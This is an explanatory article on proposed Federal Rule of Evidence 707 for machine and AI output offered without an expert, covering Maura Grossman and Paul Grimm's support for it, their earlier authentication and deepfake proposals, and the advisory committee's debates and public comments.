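# Maura Grossman on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

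## What would Rule 707 do, and what gap is it meant to fill?

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party in a United States federal court offers machine output as evidence, including the output of artificial intelligence, without calling an expert to support it. The output would have to meet the same reliability test as a human expert's opinion. The federal judiciary published the draft for public comment in August 2025. It is not in force, and its drafters have since resumed work on it.

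Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm were among those who wrote to support Rule 707, though they raised reservations about its wording in their joint letter of January 2026. Grossman, a lawyer and research professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, is known for her work on software that sorts the huge sets of documents parties exchange before trial. Grimm is a retired federal trial judge who has written for years on electronic evidence.

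### The test for human experts

Witnesses for the most part tell a jury what they saw, heard or did. Experts may give opinions, and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the conditions. The witness must first be an expert at all, by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". The party offering the testimony, known as the proponent, must then show four things, which the rule letters (a) to (d):

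- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An engineer who blames a crash on the brakes needs enough measurements from the car, a reliable way to analyse them, and some evidence that she followed that method in this case.

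The demand for reliability goes back to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to screen scientific testimony before a jury hears it. The Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. A pretrial hearing on those questions is called a Daubert hearing. A 2000 amendment wrote the standard into Rule 702, with the judge as gatekeeper, according to the law firm RumbergerKirk's short history, *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*.

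Many judges still left the conditions to the jury. If an expert had too little data, the judge admitted the opinion and let jurors weigh the weakness. A further amendment, meant to stop this, took effect on 1 December 2023 after six years of work, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024). (Daniel Capra, a law professor, writes drafts for the evidence rules committee as its Reporter.) The proponent must now show the court that each condition is "more likely than not" to hold, a standard lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence (Carlton Fields, *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*).

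### A match with nobody to question

Suppose a camera films a robbery, and police run a still from the video through facial-recognition software, which returns the defendant's name. That match can reach a jury in three ways.

The prosecution may call an analyst who understands the software and whose opinion relies on the match. Rule 702 then applies to her opinion and to her reliance on the software, and the defence can ask her how often the software picks the wrong face.

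It may instead call the technician who ran the search. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the drafting committee, described this witness as someone who only "pressed the button" and could not explain the software. The technician tells the jury what came up on the screen but offers no opinion of his own. Since nobody presents him as an expert, Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

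Or the prosecution may call no witness. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate a record from an electronic process with a written certificate from a qualified person. Authentication requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party offering it says it is. According to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Minutes* (2025), Capra explained in June 2025 that a certificate sufficient for authentication would not be enough where the judge has to find reliability by a preponderance of the evidence. The certificate can establish that the printout came from the software, but not that the software found the right man, and here too Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

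Capra had used a different example a month earlier, recorded in the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025). The defence disputes what a video shows and sharpens it with an AI tool that is wrong for the job. The result is authentic because it is what the defence claims it to be, an enhanced version of the video, but it may be badly misleading. The hearsay rule does not help with such output, because its remedy for statements made outside court is cross-examination and, as Furman (2025) pointed out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, nobody can cross-examine a machine.

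In May 2025 the committee had little evidence of how often parties offer machine output without an expert. One member had never seen it admitted without a witness and asked for concrete examples. Furman had not seen the practice in his courtroom, though he expected to soon. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, said that the department normally calls an expert and that Rule 702 already covers machine evidence.

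The court decisions in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) do not quite fit the gap either. In *Washington v. Puloka* a state judge excluded an AI-enhanced video, and in *Matter of Weber* a New York judge rejected damages figures that came partly from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. Both cases involved an expert who could not explain the tool, and the evidence failed the state's ordinary test for experts. Two federal judges in New York refused to rely on ChatGPT's answers about reasonable hourly rates for lawyers. Those answers came without an expert to vouch for them, but a jury was never going to hear them.

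The argument for the rule in 2025 was largely that the existing rules left a gap that someone would use. According to Furman, the public comments provided stronger support, with the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association among those telling the committee that courts were already admitting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

### The text, phrase by phrase

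The committee chose to write a new rule instead of amending Rule 702. Furman explained that Rule 702 had changed as recently as 2023 and that, because it covers experts of every kind, a subdivision on machines would have been out of place there and hard to draft.

Proposed Rule 707 has two sentences, printed in the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025). The first applies when "machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness" and the evidence "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". The judge may then admit it "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)". The second sentence exempts "the output of simple scientific instruments".

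Furman proposed the words "without an expert witness" at the May meeting, after Shapiro objected that an expert who used software might have to satisfy two rules. That wording leaves expert testimony to Rule 702 alone. Another judge asked whether the text should cover only output introduced without any witness. Furman thought it should not, because a party could introduce the same output through a lay witness. The rule therefore covers the output in the facial-recognition example whether it is offered through the technician or the certificate.

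To apply the phrase "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness", the judge imagines a witness who states the machine's result as her own conclusion, and asks whether that would be expert opinion. The statement "this face is the defendant's, according to a comparison of thousands of measurements" would qualify. Some committee members feared that the rule would also cover ordinary computer records, such as proof that a defendant had typed "where can I buy a gun?" into Google. Capra answered that the fact of a search involves nothing expert. The word "witness" stands alone after several edits. One draft said "human witness" and a later one said "expert witness", but "expert" was dropped after Furman noticed that it made the condition circular, since everything an expert witness testifies to as an expert is subject to Rule 702.

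The drafters cited only "702(a)-(d)", which leaves out Rule 702's opening requirement of a qualified witness. Capra told the judges reviewing the draft that the committee had not thought it appropriate to include that language. The four elements still don't fully suit machine output, because (a) refers to the expert's knowledge and (d) to the expert's opinion, and a Rule 707 case has no expert. When a practising lawyer asked how (a) could apply to a machine, Furman acknowledged that the match was awkward but said that the courts' familiarity with the four standards outweighed the drawback.

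The cross-reference also leaves the "more likely than not" wording, added in 2023, out of the published text of Rule 707, because that wording is in the opening words of Rule 702. Judges should still apply the standard through Rule 104(a), the general rule on deciding admissibility, and the drafters plainly assumed that they would. But the 2023 amendment was necessary because many judges had overlooked the standard when it was not in the text of Rule 702.

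The rule exempts "simple scientific instruments" so that courts need not hold Daubert hearings on them. The committee's examples include an electronic scale and a battery-operated digital thermometer, and it left other cases to judges. An earlier draft also exempted "routinely relied upon commercial software". Capra advised against that in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda book, because ChatGPT would soon be commercial software on which people routinely rely. He doubted that any court would hold a hearing on a digital thermometer whatever the rule said, but he saw a risk that opponents would exploit a text with no limit in it. The rule also does not apply where a judge can take judicial notice that output is reliable, that is, accept its reliability as beyond reasonable dispute, as courts already do with Google Maps.

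### What a judge would look for

In the Committee Note to Rule 707, an official commentary on how to read the rule, the committee listed its worries about machines that predict or infer. One is "function creep", the use of a process for an unintended purpose, such as using a program built to group holiday photographs to identify a robber. The committee also listed analytical error or incompleteness, inaccuracy or bias in the underlying data or formulas, and processes whose workings nobody can interpret.

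It expected judges to ask, in particular, whether the inputs are good enough, including a machine-learning system's training data, and whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand." For the facial-recognition match, a judge would want to know whether the training data included enough faces like the defendant's, and whether anyone had measured the error rate on dim footage shot from above, not just on passport photographs. An earlier draft of the Note illustrated the same point with DNA software, which would have had to be validated on small mixed samples from several people, probably relatives, if the case involved samples like that. The committee cut the example after Shapiro objected that such software does not rely on AI.

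Element (b), sufficient facts or data, would focus on the system's input, here the still from the video. The proponent would also have to give the kind of advance notice required for expert opinions and test reports.

The committee wrote in the Note that it did not mean to encourage parties to replace live experts with machines. In November 2025, while comments were still coming in, it tentatively agreed to add that the standards would be difficult, and sometimes impossible, to meet without expert testimony, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* of December 2025.

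### From draft to public comment

The Supreme Court issues the federal rules of evidence under the Rules Enabling Act, but they begin in the Judicial Conference, the policymaking body of the federal courts. Its Advisory Committee drafts proposed rules, and the Standing Committee above it (the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure) decides whether to publish them. The public normally has at least six months to comment. The Advisory Committee then reviews the comments and decides whether to proceed. If it does, the rule needs the approval of the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and takes effect unless Congress intervenes.

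Rule 707 entered this process without its drafters' full support. On 2 May 2025 the Advisory Committee voted 8 to 1 to seek publication, with the Department of Justice opposed. Furman and one other member said they were voting to invite comment, not to endorse eventual adoption. A colleague warned that the public would probably assume the rule was on track for adoption anyway. On 10 June, Furman told the Standing Committee that his committee was agnostic on whether the rule should ever become law. The Standing Committee approved publication over the department's objection. Shapiro argued that the term "machine-generated evidence" covered far more than the expert-like AI results she took to be the rule's real target.

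Proposed Rule 707 was published on 15 August 2025, in a package that could have taken effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest. The Advisory Committee scheduled online public hearings for 15 and 29 January 2026. Thirteen witnesses were due to speak at the second, according to the transcript of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Grossman and Grimm dated their letter 25 January, and the comment period closed on 16 February. In May 2026 the committee decided to redraft the rule and study it further, so it has fallen behind the original timetable.

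## What had Grossman and Grimm proposed before Rule 707?

Grossman and Grimm had drafted two rules of their own before they wrote to support Rule 707, and the Advisory Committee had adopted neither. In their January 2026 letter, they identified three problems with AI evidence.

- Acknowledged AI-generated evidence is evidence that all parties agree came from an AI system, such as the facial-recognition match. The proponent has to authenticate it.
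- Unacknowledged AI-generated evidence is an item that one side offers as genuine and the other side says AI made. If the objector is right, it is a deepfake.
- Acknowledged AI-generated evidence also needs a standard of admissibility, and a witness qualified to show that the evidence meets it.

Their amendment to Rule 901(b)(9) dealt with authentication, and their new Rule 901(c) dealt with deepfakes. Rule 707 takes up the standard of admissibility.

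Grossman and Grimm first proposed a single provision, which they presented to the committee in October 2023. As Capra explained in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2024), it would have applied if the proponent conceded that AI had generated an item, or if the opponent gave "a factual basis for suspecting" it. The proponent would then have had to describe the software and show that it had produced reliable results. Capra found this helpful, partly because merely alleging a deepfake would have had no effect. But the provision works poorly for disputed recordings, since a plaintiff who insists that a voicemail is real has no AI program to describe. Grossman and Grimm submitted two separate rules for the committee's November 2024 meeting.

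### "Accurate", or "valid and reliable"?

Rule 901(b)(9) gives an example of adequate authentication for anything generated by a process or system, in which the proponent describes the process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, Grossman and Grimm (2025) proposed replacing "accurate" with "valid and reliable". For items the proponent acknowledged were AI-generated, the example would also call for evidence that "describes the training data and software or program that was used" and "shows that they produced valid and reliable results in this instance".

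Grossman and Grimm object to the word "accurate" because a lucky answer can satisfy it. They point out that a broken watch is accurate twice a day but is useless for telling the time.

The wording goes back to *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (2021), which Grimm and Grossman wrote with the computer scientist Gordon Cormack. They defined validity as whether, and how accurately, a system measures what it is intended to measure, and reliability as whether it produces the same or nearly the same result in the same circumstances. An AI system should have both before anyone trusts it.

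Target shooting illustrates the difference between reliability and validity. A marksman whose shots all land close together at the top left of the target is reliable but not valid. If his shots scatter evenly around the bullseye, they are right on average, but no single shot can be counted on to hit it. Facial-recognition software that matches a photograph to the same wrong man every time is also reliable but not valid, and running the search again would not reveal the mistake.

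The watch fits these definitions less neatly, because a stopped watch is consistent but not valid. Grossman and Grimm can call it unreliable because "reliably" elsewhere in the 2021 article means consistently producing accurate results, which combines consistency and validity. Rule 702 also uses "reliable" in that broad sense, and Grossman and Grimm treat the word as covering both in the January 2026 letter.

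Because there was no rule on AI, the 2021 article also suggested that judges use Rule 702 and the Daubert questions to decide whether AI output is authentic. It based this on Rule 102, which tells courts to read the evidence rules in a way that promotes fairness and the development of the law. Under this approach, a proponent who can answer those questions well has authenticated the output. The suggestion came nearly four years before the draft of Rule 707 and is close to the idea behind it, except that it works through authentication. Grossman and Grimm repeated the passage in 2025 and described their amendment as a "recipe" that lawyers could follow.

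But parties would not have had to follow the amended example, because Rule 901(b) only gives examples. Grossman and Grimm counted it as an advantage that the proponent could still authenticate AI evidence in any other way. A party with poorly tested software would have good reason to choose another way. Even a party who used the amended example would need only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the software valid and reliable, whereas under Rule 707 the party would have to persuade the judge.

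Capra approved of the word "reliable", since Rule 702 uses it and the worries about experts and AI are much the same. One of his own redrafts of the amendment had "reliable" without "valid", and he offered it on the assumption that there would be no Rule 707. He had broader doubts about writing special rules for new technology. In 2014 the committee had considered special authentication rules for emails, texts and social media posts and decided against them. Capra recalled four reasons:

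- the existing examples were flexible enough;
- new ones would overlap with them and cause confusion;
- a list of factors might mislead courts into weighing every factor equally;
- a rule takes at least three years to make, so it could be out of date on arrival, which he called "the MySpace problem".

He thought that the courts' later experience had borne the decision out, though he did not regard it as settling the question for deepfakes.

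Grossman and Grimm concede that technology-neutral rules are usually wise and that judges and lawyers could get by with the present ones. But they argue that the amendment is small, and that more exact wording and a known way to comply would prevent some arguments. That makes the amendment a convenience, and it became less valuable once the committee had drafted Rule 707. In a later version of the Note to that rule, the drafters say that evidence that passes the reliability test automatically satisfies example (9).

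### One voicemail under three rules

The case for the deepfake proposal is stronger. Grossman and Grimm illustrate it with a plaintiff who offers a voicemail in which the defendant appears to threaten her. The defendant says that he never left it, and that somebody cloned his voice from a sample, perhaps a YouTube clip, and typed in the words.

Under the present Rule 901, the plaintiff need only testify that she knows the defendant's voice and recognises it. If the defendant's lawyer merely replies that anyone can fake a voicemail these days, the judge will let the jury hear the recording. If the defendant instead calls a forensic expert who has found signs of AI in the recording, a reasonable jury could decide either way, so the rules leave the decision to the jury. The jurors therefore have to hear the threat to decide whether he made it. If they conclude that he did not, they are supposed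 to disregard it.

Grossman and Grimm call this a "catch 22", and the need for a special rule depends largely on whether they are right. Capra gave the traditional view that jurors will disregard an item they find inauthentic, "so no real damage is done". Grossman and Grimm think recordings are different. They cite research on how audio and video affect jurors, and argue that a fake recording may prejudice jurors irreparably even if they decide it is probably fake.

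Rule 403 also allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value, or worth as proof. Grossman and Grimm read two decisions, *Huddleston v. United States* and *Johnson v. Elk Lake School District*, as allowing the judge to weigh prejudice against probative value before the jury hears the voicemail. But both cases concerned evidence of a person's other misconduct, and a court might not extend them to deepfakes. The rule also strongly favors admission, and the more important the voicemail is to the case, the more prejudice the defendant has to show.

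Their Rule 901(c) would instead favor exclusion once the defendant demonstrated that "a jury reasonably could find that the evidence has been altered or fabricated" using AI. The plaintiff would then have to demonstrate that "its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the defendant. They took this test from Rule 609(a)(1)(B), which governs the use of a criminal defendant's past convictions to attack his credibility when he testifies. This was a change from 2023, when, by Capra's account, they saw no need for a higher standard of proof.

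In October 2024 Capra produced a version that copied their opening almost word for word but replaced the balancing test at the end. Once the defendant had made his showing, the plaintiff would have to prove to the judge that the voicemail was more likely than not authentic, which Capra called the "logical conclusion". The committee's current working draft, which Furman included in his May 2026 report, has the same structure. The opponent must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", which is Grossman and Grimm's threshold in different words. The proponent must then prove authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI and normally requires the opponent to give notice before trial.

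Both versions put the first burden on the party claiming the evidence is fake. Capra had criticised other scholars' proposals that would have required more proof for every video or photograph, including wedding photographs and surveillance tapes. Courts already disregard a claim that an account was hacked until the objector offers some evidence of it, and Capra wanted the same for deepfakes.

The forensic expert would get the defendant past the first stage under either version, but the versions differ after that. Under the committee's draft, the plaintiff's testimony that she recognises the defendant's voice would ordinarily no longer be enough, because a good clone would also sound like him to her. She would need more evidence, perhaps the phone company's record of the call or her own phone for an examiner to inspect. If the judge then thinks the voicemail is slightly more likely real than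 fake, it passes the authenticity test, and the jury hears it unless Rule 403 keeps it out. The defendant can still argue to the jury that it is fake. If the judge thinks it is slightly more likely fake, the judge excludes it.

Under Grossman and Grimm's version, the judge's view of authenticity does not by itself decide whether the voicemail is admitted. She might think it probably real and still exclude it, because nothing else supports the plaintiff's story and the threat is so vile that jurors would hold it against the defendant whatever they thought of the expert. If the message were milder, she might admit a recording she doubted more. Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about legal technology, defended this approach in an article excerpted in the November 2024 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024). He wrote that when authenticity is a close question, the judge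 should admit the evidence if the prejudice is small and exclude it if the prejudice is great. He accused Capra of treating authenticity as a yes-or-no matter when it is often a question of degree.

Grossman and Grimm were more generous, calling Capra's version a "significant improvement" on the present rules, though one that "may not go far enough". They object that it leaves the judge to work out for herself whether a recording is real. Research shows that people without special training, including judges, are bad at this, and the parties may not have an expert to help. A balancing test would let the judge consider the whole situation, including whether other evidence supports the recording.

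This is not a very good argument for balancing. If the voicemail is a fake, it proves nothing against the defendant, so the judge cannot assess its probative value without some idea of how likely it is to be real. Grossman and Grimm do not trust her to make that estimate. Supporting evidence also bears on authenticity, so she would consider it under the committee's draft too. The test's familiarity is not much of a recommendation either. In May 2026 the committee voted 7 to 2 to make Rule 609(a)(1)(B) stricter, after concluding that many courts had misapplied it. Balancing does, however, take into account how much harm a mistake would do. If jurors really cannot forget a fake, the defendant gets little protection from a judge who need only be 51% sure that a recording is genuine, and the committee's draft leaves any further protection to Rule 403.

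### Why the committee has held Rule 901(c) back

The committee rejected all the amendments before it in the spring of 2024, according to Losey's own account, *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* (e-Discovery Team, 2024). Grimm said, more mildly, that the members had only told him they were not ready. Losey called the delay reckless and predicted that the committee would keep doing whatever Capra advised. Capra included the attack in his next memo and commented that he wished he had that much power.

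By May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had worked on deepfakes at six successive meetings and had "prepared, but not approved" a Rule 901(c), according to its 2026 agenda book. The members largely agreed on what such a rule should do but disagreed on whether courts needed one.

The best evidence they had was a survey that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, had sent to every district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge. Furman reported that 931 judges (45%) answered and that only 15 of them, fewer than 2%, had ever dealt with a deepfake challenge. The survey could count only challenges, however, so it would miss any fake that nobody objected to. Of the judges who had never met a challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking into one, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended. The survey also turned up a defendant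 who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating a recording that got another person indicted.

Capra had found a few court decisions. In one, a federal court in Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible claim that it was a deepfake. In another, a New York appeals court excluded a video as insufficiently authenticated, and a dissenting judge complained that the proponent would now have to prove in every case that the evidence wasn't fake. Capra said Rule 901(c) would have changed both results.

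Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Department of Justice, thought the existing rules were adequate. She expected the new rule to encourage deepfake claims, some in the middle of a trial, and to force the government to hire experts routinely. Another member said that courts had long dealt with forgeries and that offering fake evidence is already a crime. Furman answered that AI fakes are different because they are so easy to make and hard to detect, and because jurors find it hard to disregard a recording they have seen or heard.

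The members also disagreed about how hard it would be to trigger the rule. Shapiro asked how anyone could produce evidence of fabrication if the best fakes are undetectable. If no one could, the rule would seldom help the people it is meant for. Capra thought indirect signs would be enough, such as where on a device the file had come from. Furman worried that the rule would be too easy to trigger, since a defendant might need only to swear that he was not the man in the video. Parties with genuine recordings would then often have to pay to prove them genuine. Riana Pfefferkorn, then a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had warned that a higher bar would put litigants with fewer resources at a disadvantage, in comments reproduced in the 2024 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

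Software that could spot fakes would make this easier, but deepfake makers can use each new detector to train their programs until the fakes get past it, as Capra explained in his 2024 essay. Grossman told Thomson Reuters that courts cannot yet "count on the reliability of the automated tools" and that most computer scientists consider the problem tricky. OpenAI and Meta have also warned that deepfakes could cause trouble for American courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

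In May 2026 Furman proposed a small conference of AI experts and trial lawyers for the committee's autumn meeting, and nobody objected. The members intend to keep a finished text of Rule 901(c) in reserve so that they can move quickly if they decide courts need it. Adoption would still be slow, as Furman pointed out that the rule could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028 even if they had published it that summer.

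## Why do Grossman and Grimm support the rule, and how strong are their arguments?

In their January 2026 letter, Grossman and Grimm (2026) explain that they had not previously written to the committee about Rule 707 or asked to testify, but that the "many negative comments" persuaded them to give their view. In his April 2026 memo, included in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Capra goes through the comments in docket order. The eight just before Grossman and Grimm's all opposed the rule or asked the committee to wait.

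The final count was more even. Of the 59 comments on the rule, Capra found that 27 opposed it, 27 supported it subject to changes, and three supported it as written.

In their letter, Grossman and Grimm give four arguments for the rule. They argue that Rule 702 already covers the right questions about AI, and that the new rule need not lead to a hearing in every case. They also argue that it would stop parties from vouching for a tool through a witness who only knows how to use it, and from relying on a certificate alone.

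### Borrowing Rule 702

Grossman and Grimm argue that AI output inherently involves technical matters "beyond the knowledge of lay juries and most judges", so someone has to check its reliability before a jury hears it. They call Rule 702 "purpose-made" for that. Judges and lawyers know its factors, the recent amendment strengthened it, and the Supreme Court has explained the test in Daubert and two later cases. Because courts need guidance quickly, Grossman and Grimm think borrowing this test makes more sense than writing a new one.

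The Department of Justice replied that the rule would have no effect. In its view, Rule 702 already applies if the output needs an expert, and Rule 707 would not apply if it doesn't. Judges can also use the authentication rules and Rule 611(a), which lets them control how parties present evidence. The department asked for real cases in which these rules had failed.

The first half of that dilemma assumes what is in dispute, because Rule 702 does not clearly cover a technician who offers no opinion. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first had the idea for the rule, said the gap arises when the program does most or all of the analysis and the witness adds no conclusion that needs expertise.

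Capra also reviewed the alternatives and found that none tests reliability. Some commenters had suggested Rule 403, but a judge weighing evidence under that rule must assume that the jury will believe it. In *United States v. Evans*, an appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to exclude a birth certificate on the ground that he doubted it. Capra had once collected 25 kinds of action that courts had taken under Rule 611(a), another alternative, and none involved excluding evidence as unreliable.

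At the first public hearing, on 15 January 2026, the retired lawyer Thomas Allman and Capra disagreed about whether the gap matters in practice. According to the transcript published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Allman had searched for cases in which a party offered AI output without an expert and had found almost none. He said anyone who tried it would be "a fool", because cross-examination would discredit the witness. Capra answered that police officers who had only pressed the button were already introducing facial-recognition matches in criminal cases, and that "it seems to be working".

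Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender's office in Idaho, said a search like Allman's would find so little because trial judges often settle these questions without a written opinion, and no appeal follows. That is plausible, but it also means nobody knows how common the practice is. Allman was also cautious because he had spent years on a federal rule about sanctions, which the rulemakers wrote in 2006 before they understood the problem and had to redo in 2015.

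Other critics accepted that AI output needs a reliability test but wanted one written for machines. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, complained that readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit algorithms. The American Association for Justice, the main association of plaintiffs' lawyers, quoted this with approval in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) and remarked on the two groups' "rare agreement". The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) made a similar point in *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026). The elements of Rule 702 assume a person with specialised knowledge who can answer questions, and NACDL asked who would explain the training data without one.

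Capra took five criteria that the Innocence Project had proposed for machines and matched each to Rule 702. For example, whether the training data represent the relevant population is a question about sufficient data, and whether something went wrong in a particular run is partly a question about reliable application. He also pointed out that separate criteria would create two tests for the same tool. Rule 702 would govern if an expert relied on the facial-recognition software, but a different test would apply if the prosecution offered the match without an expert, so the same match might pass one test and fail the other.

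He found support in two cases where courts had already tested AI under the standards for experts. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had used two software tools to value eight patents. The expert could not explain how the first tool calculated its score for a patent's importance. He understood the second, which its makers advertised as AI-powered, but he had given all its input factors, including the number of inventors on a patent, equal weight without any reason.

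In *Matter of Weber*, the expert had checked his damages figures with Copilot but could not remember what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. The court asked Copilot the same question several times and got a different figure each time. When asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, Copilot answered that experts should verify them.

Capra concluded that the courts are applying the Daubert standards to AI quite well, and that a party who calls no expert should have to prove as much as one who does. The second conclusion is hard to dispute, but these cases don't provide enough evidence for the first. *Weber* was a state case, so Rule 702 did not apply, and the problem in *Jackson* was how the expert had used the AI tool. Both experts were so badly prepared that almost any test would have excluded them. In a third case, *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight*, a federal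 court in New York admitted the opinion of an engineer who had asked ChatGPT to confirm that a log-splitting tool was defective. He had already reached his opinion independently, so the court did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was reliable.

A system that does well in tests but whose answers nobody can explain would be harder to judge. Allman suggested presuming evidence from such a system inadmissible. Under a later draft of the committee's Note, judges would exclude it in most cases, but the proponent could respond with validation studies showing a low error rate.

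That answer has its own risk. An article by Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, excerpted in the agenda book, describes a system that seemed to have learned to recognise horses but was really detecting a copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures. Tests on more pictures from the same collection would have shown a very low error rate. A judge would discover the problem only by asking about pictures without the tag. Rule 702 is broad enough to allow that question but does not prompt judges to ask it. This is a good reason to put a detailed checklist in the Note, but not much of a reason to write a separate test.

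John Facciola, a former magistrate judge, supported Grossman and Grimm on judges' familiarity with Rule 702, saying that applying it is "second nature" to federal judges. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association, whose members often make such rulings, did not dispute this but preferred to wait and see what problems arose.

### A hearing in every case?

Several critics worried about cost. The American Association for Justice expected "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes over evidence that courts now admit routinely. The Justice Department thought that opponents would attack a tool as a whole rather than one opinion in one case. A crime laboratory that won such a challenge would still face it from the next defendant, and later defendants would cite any loss.

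Grossman and Grimm answer that the rule "will not inevitably lead" to a Daubert hearing in every case. They expect judges, early on, to order the parties to disclose any AI evidence they intend to use. The other side would then get enough discovery to decide whether to object, and the judge would decide any objections on pretrial motions.

Grossman and Grimm are almost certainly right that many cases would need no hearing, since an opponent who finds nothing wrong has no reason to ask for one. But their procedure also includes discovery and motions, which cost money too. Roth gave a better answer to the worry about cost, arguing that parties already have these disputes when an expert relies on software, and that the rule would only prevent a party from avoiding them by leaving the expert out.

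The published text does not require the procedure that Grossman and Grimm describe. It has no notice provision, and the Note only refers to the practice for experts and test reports. The Justice Department objected that the civil and criminal disclosure rules for experts refer to Rules 702, 703 and 705, but not to Rule 707. The disclosure rules also require an expert's qualifications and a list of past testimony, and a program has no obvious equivalent of either.

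The department also described a timing problem. In civil cases, judges usually set an early deadline for naming experts and a much later one for challenging them. A party that offers output without an expert might learn of an objection only after the first deadline, too late to name an expert who could respond. If the party named an expert in time and the expert testified, Rule 702 would apply and Rule 707 would be unnecessary.

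Capra did not think that a court would excuse a party from disclosure because a list of rules omitted Rule 707. He noted that Grossman and Grimm were satisfied with the reference in the Note, but concluded that a requirement in the text would probably be useful. Grossman and Grimm's second argument is therefore a prediction that judges will do something the published rule does not require. Grimm has managed enough cases for his prediction to deserve some weight, at least for civil litigation.

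It is less reassuring for criminal cases, which supply much of the evidence for the gap. According to NACDL, investigators sometimes use a new technology without the defence ever hearing about it. A lawyer cannot ask for discovery about software she does not know exists. Even when she does know, she may have to fight for the details. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a defendant sought to learn which facial-recognition program and database had led to him, and a New Jersey appeals court held that the information was relevant to reliability.

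Software companies may also claim that such details are trade secrets. Grossman and Grimm argued in their 2025 article that a party cannot use AI evidence and also refuse all discovery about it. They recommended that judges allow reasonable discovery under a protective order, which limits what the other side may do with the information.

### The witness who can only work the tool

The third argument draws on Grimm's experience as a judge. He frequently saw parties offer technical evidence through someone who was trained to use a tool but did not know how its makers had developed or tested it, how often it erred, or whether other scientists accepted it. Grossman and Grimm argue that Rule 707 would prevent parties from using such witnesses to avoid Rule 702. They add that this would reinforce Rule 701, which keeps lay witnesses from giving evidence that falls under Rule 702.

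Other commenters had seen the same thing. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that prosecutors often call police officers who testify that they used an investigative tool as they were trained to, but do not know how it works. Capra's newest example was *United States v. Gafford*, a 2025 appeal about stolen mail. A woman had mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own address and followed it to the defendant's home. The court accepted her evidence although she could not explain how the device worked. The example is mild because an AirTag's location is much less like an expert's opinion than a facial-recognition match is.

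Grimm's experience is good evidence that lawyers call the wrong witness, but it does not show how often Rule 707 would have helped. If a party presents the operator as an expert, Rule 702 already applies, and the judge can exclude her opinion for lack of a reliable method. Rule 707 matters only when the operator testifies as an ordinary witness, and the letter does not distinguish between the two situations.

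An operator is sometimes the right witness. The Justice Department pointed out that doctors regularly interpret fetal heart monitors and MRI scans in court without being able to explain how the machines work. Judges accept this because the whole profession relies on those machines.

The published text also does less than Grossman and Grimm suggest. They stress that Rule 702 requires a qualified witness, but Rule 707 leaves this out. A technician could still present a facial-recognition match if the prosecution proved the software reliable in some other way, perhaps with published tests. The technician's own assurance would not be enough, so the rule would deal with most of what Grimm complained about, but it would not guarantee that anyone qualified testified.

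Some critics thought this omission made the rule an invitation to do without experts. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) gives the example of a plaintiff's lawyer who gets a program to conclude that a merger is anti-competitive, then calls the person who typed in the data to testify because an economist would cost more. The foundation, a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise, agreed that courts should stop this but thought Rule 707 would encourage it, because a judge would only have to find the output more likely than not to be reliable. The foundation thought this standard was enough for human experts because the other side can cross-examine them, but for machine output it wanted "clear and convincing evidence" of reliability, preferably from an expert.

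NACDL expected government agencies to drop experts to save money, which would leave public defenders to find experts of their own to challenge the software. It cited a 2021 article in which Grimm, Grossman and Cormack wrote that no single person may know enough to vouch for an AI system. A court might need to hear from data scientists about the training data and from developers about the algorithm. If the proof can require several experts, a party seems unlikely to manage often without any.

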